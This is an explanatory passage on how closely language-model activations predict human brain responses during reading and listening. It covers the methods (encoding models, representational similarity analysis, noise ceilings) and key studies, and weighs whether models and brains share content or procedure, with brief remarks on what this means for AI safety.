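# How closely language model activations match human brain responses, and what the match shows

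## How a language model is compared with a brain

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of human-written text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have given the same texts to language models and to people in brain scanners. They have found that they can use the numbers a model computes while processing a text to predict part of the brain activity of a person who reads or hears it. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, used this comparison to ask whether language models process words and sentences as the human brain does or only produce similar output. Similar output may not require similar processing, because training scores only the model's predictions, and there may be many ways to get them right.

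Human minds presumably cover a small part of all the ways in which something could perceive, reason and pursue aims. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether training on human text keeps a model close to that part. Some think it does, at least roughly, because the text reflects human concepts and a model could hardly predict it well without forming similar ones. Others answer that training will preserve any mechanism that predicts well, however alien it is. If a model's concepts resemble human ones, engineers have a better chance of finding how it represents "harm" or "consent" internally and checking what it does with that representation. If they do not, human-sounding output gives little assurance about how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Brain recordings are one of the few kinds of evidence that allow a direct comparison between the internal workings of a model and those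 of a person, but they mostly come from people who are reading or listening, so they bear on comprehension far more directly than on aims.

### What the recordings capture

Most of the comparisons use one of three recording methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become active, fresh blood brings them more oxygen than they need, and the surplus changes the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up. Each image contains one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue perhaps 2 millimetres on a side. fMRI locates activity well but times it poorly. According to a review by Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), *Linguistics and human brain*, the blood response lags by roughly 4 to 8 seconds, and the signal typically peaks 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons become active. Speech is much faster than this. In *Shared computational principles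 for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) played participants a half-hour podcast of 5,113 words, or nearly three a second. If a scanner took an image every 2 seconds, each image would span five or six of those words.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids the delay. Surgeons open the skull and lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, where they pick up electrical activity with millimetre precision in space and better than millisecond precision in time. Because this requires surgery, the participants are patients, usually with epilepsy, whose doctors need the recordings to plan an operation. The electrodes cover only part of the brain. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from nine such patients with 1,339 electrodes, 1,106 of them over the left hemisphere.

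Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that accompany electrical currents in the brain, using sensors outside the head. It tracks activity by the millisecond and needs no surgery, so healthy people can take part. Locating the source of a field is difficult because many arrangements of currents inside the head would produce the same reading outside it. Zhang and colleagues put the resulting precision at between millimetres and centimetres. MEG also largely misses activity in deep structures and currents that point straight out towards the skull. Caucheteux and King analysed both MEG and fMRI recordings from 102 healthy adults, who spent about an hour in each machine reading isolated Dutch sentences of 9 to 15 words.

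Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three older datasets that many later studies have reused. In Pereira2018, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In Fedorenko2016, five patients read 52 sentences word by word during ECoG recording. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI. Small groups are common in this field and are less of a problem than in a drug trial, because researchers usually fit and test a separate statistical model for each person. A sample of five still limits how far the results generalize.

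Much of this work looks only at the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Researchers locate it in each participant with a short test, called a localizer, in which the person reads both. Pereira2018 marked out six broad regions in each hemisphere and kept the 10% of voxels in each region with the largest difference in response between the two conditions. Other teams search the whole brain. This choice affects the results because a whole-brain average includes a lot of tissue that responds little to sentences.

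### Tokens, layers and activations

Anyone who has a language model's program can read every number the model computes, exactly and without the noise of a brain scan.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training. This list is called a static embedding because it doesn't depend on context, so "bark" gets the same list whether the text is about a dog or a tree. The model then updates every token's list in a series of layers, partly by mixing in information from other tokens' lists. In GPT-type models, a token's list can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. After a few layers, the list for "bark" in "the dog's bark" differs from the list for "bark" in "the oak's bark", and each is now called a contextual embedding. The model uses the lists from the last layer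 to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one layer for one word or sentence. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion adjustable parameters (its weights), 48 layers, and 1,600 numbers per token in each layer, so a ten-token sentence yields 768,000 numbers. It is much smaller than current commercial models, but it did best overall in the comparison by Schrimpf and colleagues and has been the standard model in much of the research since.

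### Fitting an encoding model

Researchers usually compare activations with brain responses using an encoding model, a regression that predicts a brain response from the language model's activations. The regression is needed because the 1,600 numbers in an activation do not correspond to particular places in the brain. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail for the three datasets above. Pereira2018 is a convenient example.

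The participants and the language model first receive the same text. Participants saw each sentence for 4 seconds, followed by a blank interval of 4 seconds. The researchers averaged the responses over three showings to get one number per sentence for each voxel. Hadidi and colleagues gave the language model each sentence, preceded by the earlier sentences in its passage.

The brain data have one response per sentence, but the language model produces an activation for every token, so the activations must next be reduced to one list per sentence. Hadidi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: taking the activation of the last token (the full stop), averaging over all the tokens, or summing over them.

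With continuous speech, researchers must also allow for the slow blood response. For Blank2014, Hadidi and colleagues paired each fMRI image with the words that the person had heard about 4 seconds earlier. A tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, recommends the more flexible method of fitting the regression on several delayed copies of the features, to find the best mix for each voxel. The response at 30 seconds, for example, then depends on what the person perceived at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. ECoG mostly avoids the problem of delay. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the signal over 200 milliseconds for each word, then shifted that window in steps of 25 milliseconds and fitted a new regression at every step. This shows when the match is strongest, which for static embeddings was 150 to 200 milliseconds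 after the word began.

The third step is the regression itself. For a given voxel, let yᵢ be the measured response to sentence i and let xᵢ be the activation for that sentence. The prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with a list of weights w that stays the same for all sentences. Ridge regression, the standard choice, picks the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

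Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the total squared error of the predictions. The second grows with the size of the weights, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts. (The formula assumes that responses and activations have an average of zero, which saves a constant term.)

The penalty is needed because there are more weights than data points. The larger experiment in Pereira2018 has 384 sentences, while each voxel has 1,600 weights. Without a penalty, the regression can usually fit the responses in its training data exactly, including the noise, and it will then do badly on new sentences. With a single feature, for example, the best weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 8 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 0.8 with no penalty and 0.4 when λ is 10. The smaller weight fits the training data less closely but often predicts new data better.

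The right λ isn't known in advance, so Hadidi and colleagues tried zero and a range of powers of two, from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁹, and kept the value that worked best on a held-out part of the training data. Some voxels are noisier than others, and *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes a version in which each voxel gets its own λ.

Finally, the researchers apply the weights to sentences that were not used to fit the regression and compare the predicted responses with the measured ones. They can hold out whole passages (contiguous splits) or single sentences scattered among the training sentences (shuffled splits), and the choice can change the result considerably. The comparison is usually a Pearson correlation, which is 0 when predictions and measurements have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation. Some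 studies report a share of variance instead. Hadidi and colleagues use both, and they calculate the share as the reduction in squared error relative to always predicting the average response in the training data.

The result, averaged over voxels and then over people, is the brain score. Each layer of the language model has its own score, and papers commonly report the highest. Picking the best of 48 layers on the test data slightly inflates the model's score. Hadidi and colleagues report nearly identical results when they made such choices on separate data, so the inflation did not matter much, at least in their case.

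### Representational similarity analysis

An encoding model has thousands of fitted weights, so some of the match may come from the fitting. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't fit weights. It measures only whether two systems represent the same pairs of items as similar.

A researcher might compare three sentences: (A) "The dog chased the cat", (B) "A kitten fled from a hound", and (C) "The bank raised the rate". A and B describe nearly the same scene, while A and C have the same grammatical structure but almost unrelated meanings. For each pair, she calculates how similar the language model's two activations are, for instance by correlating the two lists of numbers. She does the same with the brain data, where each sentence's list contains the responses of all the voxels in some area. The invented figures below show possible results.

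| Pair | Language model | Brain area 1 | Brain area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The last step is to correlate the columns. The model's column and that of area 1 have a correlation of almost 1. The brain values are much lower throughout, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on the pattern of the values. The correlation with area 2 is about −0.58, because area 2 groups the sentences by their form, whereas the model in this example groups them by what they are about. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis. The 384 sentences of the larger Pereira2018 experiment make 73,536 pairs.

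Researchers often call such a pattern of similarities a geometry, because one can picture the sentences as points that are closer together or further apart. RSA in this plain form uses every number in the activation. An encoding model can rely on the few that help predict brain responses and ignore the rest, so a language model can have a good brain score even if its geometry is unlike the brain's. Schrimpf and colleagues repeated their comparison with an RSA-type measure, which involves no fitting, and report that their scores carried over to it.

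### The noise ceiling

A voxel responds somewhat differently each time a person reads the same sentence, but the language model's activation and any prediction made from it stay the same. The prediction can therefore capture only the part of the response that recurs. Dupré la Tour and colleagues call the share of the variance that is consistent across repetitions the explainable variance. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could reach.

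Suppose that a measured brain response is the sum of a recurring signal and unrelated noise. The noise ceiling is the correlation between a perfect prediction of the signal and the measured response. If the signal accounts for 25% of the response's variance, the ceiling is √0.25, or 0.50.

Suppose an encoding model reaches a correlation of 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.50. Dividing 0.30 by 0.50 gives 60% of the ceiling. Squaring the correlations gives shares of variance instead. The prediction, once put on the right scale, accounts for 9% of the total variance (0.30²). Since only 25% is explainable (0.50²), that is 36% of the explainable variance. The same result can therefore be reported as 60%, 36% or 9%. Papers don't always specify which measure they use, and a reader who sees only one figure can easily get the wrong impression.

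The best-known figure in this literature comes from Schrimpf and colleagues, who report that the best models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Their score is a correlation divided by the ceiling. They also give the ceilings, so one can estimate the original correlation by multiplying the score by the ceiling. The last two columns below are rough because the published scores are averages over many voxels, electrodes or regions.

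| Dataset | Ceiling | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling | Implied correlation | Implied share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 | about 10% |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 | about 3% |
| Blank2014 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 | about 0.4% |

Predictions that score "nearly 100%" therefore leave around nine tenths of the measured variation in Pereira2018 unaccounted for, and even more in Fedorenko2016. If the ceilings are right, the remainder is noise that no model of the text could predict. Squaring a score to get the share of explainable variance barely changes scores near 100% but shrinks lower ones, so the 32% for the stories in Blank2014 comes to only about 10%.

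A score expressed as a share of the ceiling is reliable only if the ceiling is, and ceilings are estimates. Caucheteux and King estimated theirs by predicting each person's responses from those of all the other participants. For fMRI, a middle layer of their language model scored 0.048 against a ceiling of 0.060, which is 80% of the ceiling and about a quarter of one percent of the total variance. The raw values are so low partly because they come from single readings of each sentence and from voxels all over the brain. For MEG, the same layer scored 0.041 against a ceiling of 0.020. A score can't exceed the true maximum, so this ceiling was too low. Other people's recordings are noisy as well, which makes them imperfect predictors and lowers the estimate. Dividing by a ceiling that is too low makes every score too high.

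A noise ceiling also doesn't show why a response recurs. A voxel that reliably responds more to long sentences has explainable variance, even if its response has nothing to do with meaning.

### What a match could mean

If an encoding model has a high brain score and the ceiling is sound, then, according to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. The weakest form of this claim is that the language model and the brain both carry some of the same facts about a sentence, such as its topic. A stronger form adds that they arrange sentences in a similar geometry, which RSA tests. Even the stronger form concerns only which information is present and how it is arranged.

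A stronger claim is that the two systems share a procedure, meaning that they compute the information by similar steps. Matching outputs are not enough to show this. For example, two people might work out which day of the week a date falls on, one by looking it up in a printed calendar and the other by counting the days from today and taking the remainder after dividing by seven. When neither makes a mistake, their answers are identical, so the answers don't reveal that the methods differ. An observer could tell the methods apart by examining the intermediate steps, or by comparing how long each person takes and what mistakes they make.

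Encoding models use activity inside both the language model and the brain, so they provide better evidence about how each works than a comparison of outputs alone. But the regression only shows what information is present at a middle layer, and two quite different procedures can have the same information at an intermediate stage. Zhang and colleagues therefore read a good match as evidence that language models capture dimensions that matter in human language processing. For claims about mechanism, they also want evidence from behaviour, timing, biology, and experiments that intervene on the system.

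Whether two systems take "similar steps" depends on how finely one describes the steps. Goldstein and colleagues accept that brains and language models process words through different internal mechanisms, but argue that they share three computational principles: both predict the next word before it arrives, compute how unexpected it was once it arrives, and represent words in a way that depends on context. These principles describe what each system does and in what order, so sharing them is more than sharing content, but much less than running the same algorithm. Someone who accepts the argument can still expect the model to take steps that no human reader takes.

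## The case that models and brains process language alike

The researchers who see the closest likeness between language models and brains make claims about how the two process language, not only about the content they represent. They do not claim that the two run the same algorithm. Schrimpf and colleagues, an MIT team that includes the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, call language models "viable hypotheses" for how brain tissue carries out predictive language processing. Caucheteux and King, then at Facebook AI Research, write that the models "partially converge towards brain-like solutions". *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as processing language in "surprisingly similar ways". It comes from Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, which also produced the 2022 podcast study. None of these researchers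 specifies how detailed the likeness is, and the evidence for it has changed a good deal over the years.

### Forty-three models

Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT borrowed their approach from research on vision. Neuroscientists had compared hundreds of neural networks that recognize objects in photographs, and found that the more accurate networks also tended to be better at predicting activity in the visual areas of monkeys and humans. Any single network was surely wrong as a model of the visual system, but the trend across many networks suggested which properties made a network resemble the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues wanted to find a similar trend for language, so they tested 43 models instead of one or two.

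The models fell into three families. The simplest were static embeddings, such as GloVe. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and the models behind today's chatbots, let each token draw directly on information from other tokens. Static embeddings did badly on all three datasets, and the best transformers did very well. GPT-2 XL came close to the noise ceiling on two of them, whereas earlier models had typically captured at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. GPT-2 XL did much worse on the stories in Blank2014, and the team suggests that following a story may require more long-range context than such models handle well.

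This result looks much weaker after reanalysis by other researchers. The high scores depend on shuffled splits, which Hadidi and colleagues concluded are not a reliable way to test a model. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports scores of about 0.35 with single sentences held out and about 0.10 with whole passages held out.

The original team also found that a model's rank on one dataset helped to predict its rank on another. Across the 43 models, scores from the two experiments in Pereira2018 had a correlation of 0.94, and scores from Pereira2018 had correlations of 0.50 with those from Fedorenko2016 and 0.63 with those from Blank2014. This makes it unlikely that the best models merely suited the quirks of one set of sentences, but it doesn't exclude a flaw in the method that could favour the same models on every dataset.

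They also tested whether the models could predict behaviour. In an online experiment, 179 people read stories by pressing a key to reveal each word, and the computer recorded how long they spent on it. A regression from GPT-2 XL's last layer predicted these reading times nearly as well as the noise allowed, and models with higher brain scores tended to predict reading times better too (a correlation of 0.65). Reading times show where people find a text difficult, so they give more information about the course of processing than a blurred fMRI image does. GPT-2's activations therefore contain information about which words will slow a person down, although the model itself doesn't slow down at hard words.

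Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimized to predict what comes next in order to extract meaning. They concluded this mainly because models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores. But untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets, while lists of random numbers as long as its activations, one list for each word, stayed below 15%. The team took this as a sign that the architecture itself is somewhat brain-like. They compared training to a child's learning, and engineers' search for better architectures to evolution, or rather selective breeding. Their interpretation is possible, but an untrained model knows no English, so its score could equally mean that a regression can predict a fair amount of brain activity from something much simpler than language processing.

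### Thousands of small networks

Ready-made models differ in size, training text and training task at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects the brain score. Caucheteux and King therefore trained 36 small transformers of their own, with 4 to 12 layers, all on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Half learned to predict the next word, and half learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. The researchers saved each network at about 100 points during training, giving about 3,600 networks to compare with the brain recordings. They had usable fMRI data from 100 people and usable MEG data from 92 or 95 (the paper gives both figures).

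This design let Caucheteux and King test for convergence, which they define as a match with the brain that grows as the network gets better at its task. A network with hundreds of numbers per word might match the brain by luck, since some of those numbers are bound to be useful to a regression. The match might also shrink during training, if learning the best way to predict words moves the network away from what the brain does. The untrained networks already had an average fMRI score of 0.019, so something other than knowledge of language accounts for part of the match. Scores rose as the networks got better at predicting words, and a trained middle layer reached 0.048. They fell somewhat in the very best networks, which is one reason Caucheteux and King claim only partial convergence. They speculate that these networks had become too specialized in a task that is only part of what the brain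 does.

Caucheteux and King used the MEG recordings to estimate when three kinds of features for each word predicted brain activity: the output of an image-recognition network that had seen a picture of the word, the word's static embedding, and its contextual embedding from a middle layer. The image features predicted activity in the visual cortex best at about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. Static embeddings began to improve the predictions at about 200 milliseconds, in an area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize written words, and their contribution peaked at around 400 milliseconds. The contribution of contextual embeddings peaked at about one second.

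Any competent reader would be expected to process the look of a word first, then its meaning, then its meaning in context, but the sequence does suggest that a model's division into an input layer and later layers corresponds to something in the brain. The late peak is odd, and it surprised the researchers, who suggest that their sentences were complex and took time to put together. The pace of the experiment may also have contributed. A new word appeared roughly every 650 milliseconds, so after a second the participants were already reading the next one, and a contextual embedding contains a good deal of information about which word is likely to come next.

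### Words in context

The podcast study from Hasson's group, published a month later, dealt more directly with context. Goldstein and colleagues described three principles shared by language models and the brain, namely prediction, surprise and contextual representation. For prediction, they reported brain activity related to a word before the speaker said it. For surprise, they reported stronger activity about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word began. Their evidence for contextual representation came from comparing static and contextual embeddings of the same words.

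If the brain responds differently to "shot" when the speaker means a photograph and when the speaker means a drink, then contextual embeddings should predict the responses better. They did. In the left hemisphere, GloVe predicted activity significantly at 160 electrodes and GPT-2's contextual embeddings did so at 208. Of these, 71 were electrodes where GloVe had failed, mostly in areas that are known to combine information over longer stretches of speech. (By subtraction, about 23 electrodes went the other way.)

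GPT-2's embeddings might just be better descriptions of words in general, so the group removed the context from them. They averaged the embeddings for every occurrence of a word such as "monkey" in the podcast, and the advantage over GloVe disappeared. In another test, they swapped embeddings between occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence got the embedding of "monkey" from another, and the predictions got substantially worse. They also tried a cruder kind of context by joining the GloVe embeddings of the ten preceding words. This beat GloVe alone but did worse than GPT-2 at predicting activity before the word began.

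Finally, they worked in the other direction and tried to identify words from the brain recordings. They trained a second neural network to turn the recorded activity into an embedding, then looked for the words whose embeddings were closest to it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.74 with GPT-2's embeddings. With GloVe's it scored 0.68, no better than with arbitrary lists of numbers.

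The swapping test is the most persuasive of these because the word stays the same and only the context changes. It shows that GPT-2 and the brain adjust their representations of a word to its context in partly similar ways. But it may be weak evidence that they use the same procedure. Any system that understands "shot" must distinguish the camera sense from the whisky sense, and two systems could arrive at similar distinctions by very different means.

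### Layers and moments

The 2025 paper by Goldstein and colleagues addresses more directly whether models and brains use similar procedures, because it compares their intermediate steps. If the brain carries out, over time, a series of transformations similar to those in GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, then early layers should best predict the brain's early response to a word, and later layers its later response.

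The group used the same podcast recordings, in which seven of the nine patients had suitable electrodes. For each layer, they reduced the 1,600 numbers per word to the 50 combinations that varied most across the podcast's words. They then fitted a separate regression for every electrode at each of 161 time lags, from 2 seconds before the word began to 2 seconds after, in 25-millisecond steps. They averaged the results over the electrodes in each brain area, which gave each layer a curve showing how well it predicted activity there at each lag. For each area, they then calculated the correlation between layer number and the lag at which the layer's curve peaked, across all 48 layers.

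The researchers ran the analysis separately for 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly with its first guess and for 1,808 words that were not among its top five guesses.

| Area | Electrodes | Layer–lag correlation, predicted words | Layer–lag correlation, unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | no clear order | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
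| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The first area is near the auditory cortex and mainly processes speech sounds, so the lack of order there fits the theory. The inferior frontal gyrus contains Broca's area, one of the classic language areas. The group found a similar pattern with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers.

These correlations can't be compared with brain scores of 0.05 or 0.3, because they measure something else. A layer–lag correlation of 0.85 means that the layers peak in nearly the right order. It doesn't measure how well any layer predicts the brain's activity, and it would be just as high if the peaks were closely bunched. The lags themselves show the size of the effect. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after, a spread of half a second,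 though this comes from only six electrodes. In the inferior frontal gyrus the peaks were closer together, with an average lag of around 150 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 70 to 95, depending on the part of the area. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the list it receives. The 48 points are therefore far from independent, and the tiny p-values reported for the correlations probably overstate the certainty. A separate analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients still found that later layers peaked later.

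The same order could have a less interesting explanation. The researchers wanted to give the model no more information than a listener has before hearing a word, so they took each word's activations from the position of the word before it. At that position, the early layers mostly represent the previous word, while the late layers represent the model's prediction of the next one. Since the listener heard the previous word first, early layers would match earlier brain activity simply because they represent an earlier word.

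Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this possibility. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions, so that each set moved in a straight line from one to the other. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the blends. This rules out the simplest form of the alternative, but the real layers may still pass from the previous word to the next in a less regular way that produces most of the order. The results for unpredicted words are mixed. When the model's prediction is wrong, its late layers represent the wrong word, so the alternative implies a weaker order. The order vanished in the anterior temporal area and weakened in the temporal pole, but it hardly changed in the inferior frontal gyrus.

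The group also compared GPT-2 XL with a more traditional account of language, in which the brain works up from speech sounds through word parts and grammar to meaning. They defined features for each of the four levels and ran the same analysis. The features predicted brain activity less well than the model's activations did, and the order in which the four levels peaked was not statistically significant. But with only four points, even a fairly orderly sequence can miss significance, and the researchers acknowledge that other versions of the traditional features might do better.

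The group acknowledges that transformers can process hundreds or thousands of words in parallel, while the brain takes in speech one word after another. They therefore suspect that a recurrent network, which reuses the same machinery from moment to moment, would be a better model of a language area. They also cite evidence that a layer's function can change with the input, which makes it harder to match each layer with a fixed step of human processing.

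### Choosing sentences to change brain activity

The studies described so far recorded responses to texts that the researchers had chosen for other reasons. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose the texts.

Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the responses across the whole left-hemisphere language network and all five people to get one number per sentence. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict these numbers from the activations of GPT-2 XL's 22nd layer. On held-out sentences, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses, against a ceiling of 0.56.

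Next they ran about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections through GPT-2 XL and the regression. They picked the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group includes odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while the low group is mostly plain narrative, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new participants then read all 500, mixed in with the original 1,000.

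As predicted, the response was 85.7% higher for the sentences the regression had ranked highest than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for those it had ranked lowest. These percentages are large partly because the average response to an ordinary sentence was small. When responses were standardized within each scanning session, the shifts were about 0.27 up and 0.29 down, which is modest compared with the variation from one reading to the next. Four more people read a smaller selection of 240 sentences of each of the three kinds, grouped into blocks by kind. Their responses increased by 12.9% and decreased by 56.6%, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

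In the three new people, the correlation between predicted and actual responses to individual sentences was 0.43 over all 1,500 sentences and 0.30 over the original 1,000, a fairer test because it leaves out the extremes. Tuckute and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model could have reached only 0.62 and 0.39, given how much people differ. The regression therefore reached about 69% and 77% of the attainable correlation, or roughly half and three fifths of the attainable variance.

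This is stronger evidence than an ordinary brain score for two reasons. First, the regression had to work for people whose brain data had not been used to fit it. Second, it had to work on unusual sentences. Held-out sentences normally resemble the training sentences, so a regression can do well on them by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the brain response in that particular collection. The sentences with the most extreme predictions out of 1.8 million will tend to include such a regression's worst mistakes. If GPT-2 XL's activations had been related to brain responses only by accident, the selected sentences would probably not have produced unusual responses.

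The test was also easy in that the regression had to predict only the overall level of activity, which many things can affect. The researchers had people rate the sentences and found that the language network responded more to sentences that seemed uncommon and less to sentences that were easy to visualize. Ratings of how common a sentence seemed had a correlation of −0.41 with the response to the original sentences, though those responses came from ten people, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.30 above. Sentences of middling grammaticality and plausibility got the strongest responses, perhaps because they look enough like language to engage the network but are hard to process. GPT-2 XL's activations predicted the responses better than a simple measure of surprisal did, so the regression wasn't relying on improbability alone, but it may still have relied on only a few such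 properties.

A model can help researchers choose inputs that change a system's response without working the way the system does. Tuckute and colleagues changed what people read. They did not alter a step inside the brain and compare the effects with the same alteration in the model, which would have tested much more directly whether the two use the same procedure. Their regression also remained accurate when they replaced GPT-2 XL with BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides of each word at once. A person reading from left to right can't do that. Accurate predictions from two models that process text so differently don't show that either one processes it as people do. The researchers say that the similarity needs to hold only for representations, not for their implementation.

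### Similar tasks, similar solutions

Even without the individual experiments, there is reason to expect some likeness. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote for one another, so they must pick up regularities that help, including grammar, word meanings and facts about the world. People need the same regularities to understand each other. If there are only a few good ways to represent them, models and brains may arrive at similar representations even if nobody designed the models to resemble brains.

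The history of language models lends this argument some support. *Making sense of transformer success* points out that engineers designed nothing specific in the transformer with the brain's language processing in mind. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, they moved from supervised translation to filling in hidden words and then to predicting the next word because each change made the systems more general, not because of neuroscientific theories of language. The paper proposes that the brain and AI probably arrived at next-word prediction independently, since it helps a system learn to understand and produce language together and the data for it are plentiful. If so, the match with brain recordings is more impressive than it would be for a model built to imitate the brain.

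Caucheteux and King argue that the partial match is a real finding, because the best representations for predicting words from huge amounts of text could have been very unlike the ones that brains learn. In a later paper, *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and King suggest that training to predict words is enough to make models converge to brain-like computations, since the match depends mainly on how well a model predicts words.

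The argument is weakest in its claim about computations, because two learners with the same data are much more likely to find the same facts than to use the same method. For example, if two people try to predict the tides from the same harbour records, both will probably discover a cycle of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, because the cycle is in the records. But one may work with printed tables and the other with trigonometry. Methods converge only if the learners also face similar limits, for instance on memory, speed or the amount of experience.

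People and models learn and use language very differently. Goldstein and colleagues note that the text used to train a language model corresponds to hundreds or thousands of years of listening, and that children learn through speech, sight and social contact. People also do much more with language than predict it. The brain has to process speech as it arrives, while a transformer can keep exact access to thousands of earlier words. A procedure that depends on that access might work very well for the model and be useless to a person.

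AI safety writers who expect training on human text to produce roughly human concepts rely on the same general argument. Having similar concepts may be enough to let us find a concept inside a model. But predicting how the model will use it in an unfamiliar situation also requires some knowledge of how the model reasons, and training on similar data is much weaker evidence that it reasons as people do.

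## The case that they share content but not procedure

Other researchers accept that brain scores are real but draw a narrower conclusion from them. They think the scores show that language models and brains encode similar information about a text, and that very different computations can yield the same information. Few of them claim to have shown that the computations do differ. They argue that a model could get a good score whether or not it works as the brain does, so the score can't show whether it does.

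### Features that suit many tasks

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models with higher brain scores are also better at predicting the next word, and they took this as a sign that the brain's language system is built for prediction too. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) tested whether performance on other tasks correlates with brain scores just as strongly.

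Antonello and Huth collected 97 representations, which are ways of turning the words of a text into lists of numbers. Some were static embeddings. Others came from the layers of models trained to predict the next word, fill in hidden words, label parts of speech, or translate English into Mandarin or German. For each representation, they fitted encoding models to fMRI data from five people who had listened to about five hours of podcast stories.

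They then measured how well each representation predicts the next word and how useful it is for language tasks in general. For the second measure, a small linear network compressed the static embeddings of the words into 20 numbers, keeping whatever best helped to reproduce the representation. Further linear networks tried to predict each of the other representations from those 20 numbers. The researchers compared the representations in pairs, so that one that gave the better predictions on 75% of the test sentences got a ratio of 75 to 25, or 3. They averaged these ratios to get each representation's generality. A last measure used the same pairwise comparison with a single target, a middle layer of the English-to-German translation model.

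Across the 97 representations, brain scores had a correlation of 0.85 with next-word prediction, 0.86 with generality, and 0.78 with usefulness for translation into German. The first correlation does not show that the brain is built to predict words. By the same reasoning, the third would show that it is built to translate into German, which none of the five participants spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth conclude that the three correlations probably have a common cause. Features that help with one broad language task tend to help with many others, and predicting brain activity is another such task.

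The training task might matter so little because different tasks require much of the same information about a text. To predict what follows "The nurses who treated the boy", a model has to encode that the subject is plural, that a verb is due, and that the topic is medical. A translator needs the same facts to choose the right German words and endings, and a listener needs them to understand who did what. If brain activity varies with any of these facts, a regression can use the model's encoding of them to predict that activity, whatever task the model learned them for. Next-word prediction also has an advantage over other training tasks, because almost any text can serve as training data. Language models may therefore fit the brain best because they have had the most data from which to learn good features.

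This explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't prove it. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that it is hard to tell which measure is the cause, because they all rise and fall together. The 97 representations come from only about 14 models, so many are layers of the same network and not independent. The generality score also starts from static embeddings, so it doesn't count any information in a representation that static embeddings lack. These problems don't affect the German example, which only has to show that a correlation between brain scores and skill at a task is poor evidence that the brain performs that task.

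Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but brain scores peaked at 60 to 80% of the way through the model and then fell steeply. In the 12-layer version, they fitted separate regressions to layer 9, to layer 12, and to both together. Adding layer 12 to layer 9 did not significantly improve the predictions anywhere in the cortex. These recordings therefore show no counterpart to the model's final steps, which turn general features of the text into a prediction of one word, though Antonello and Huth allow that fMRI may be too coarse to detect one.

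### One story in three languages

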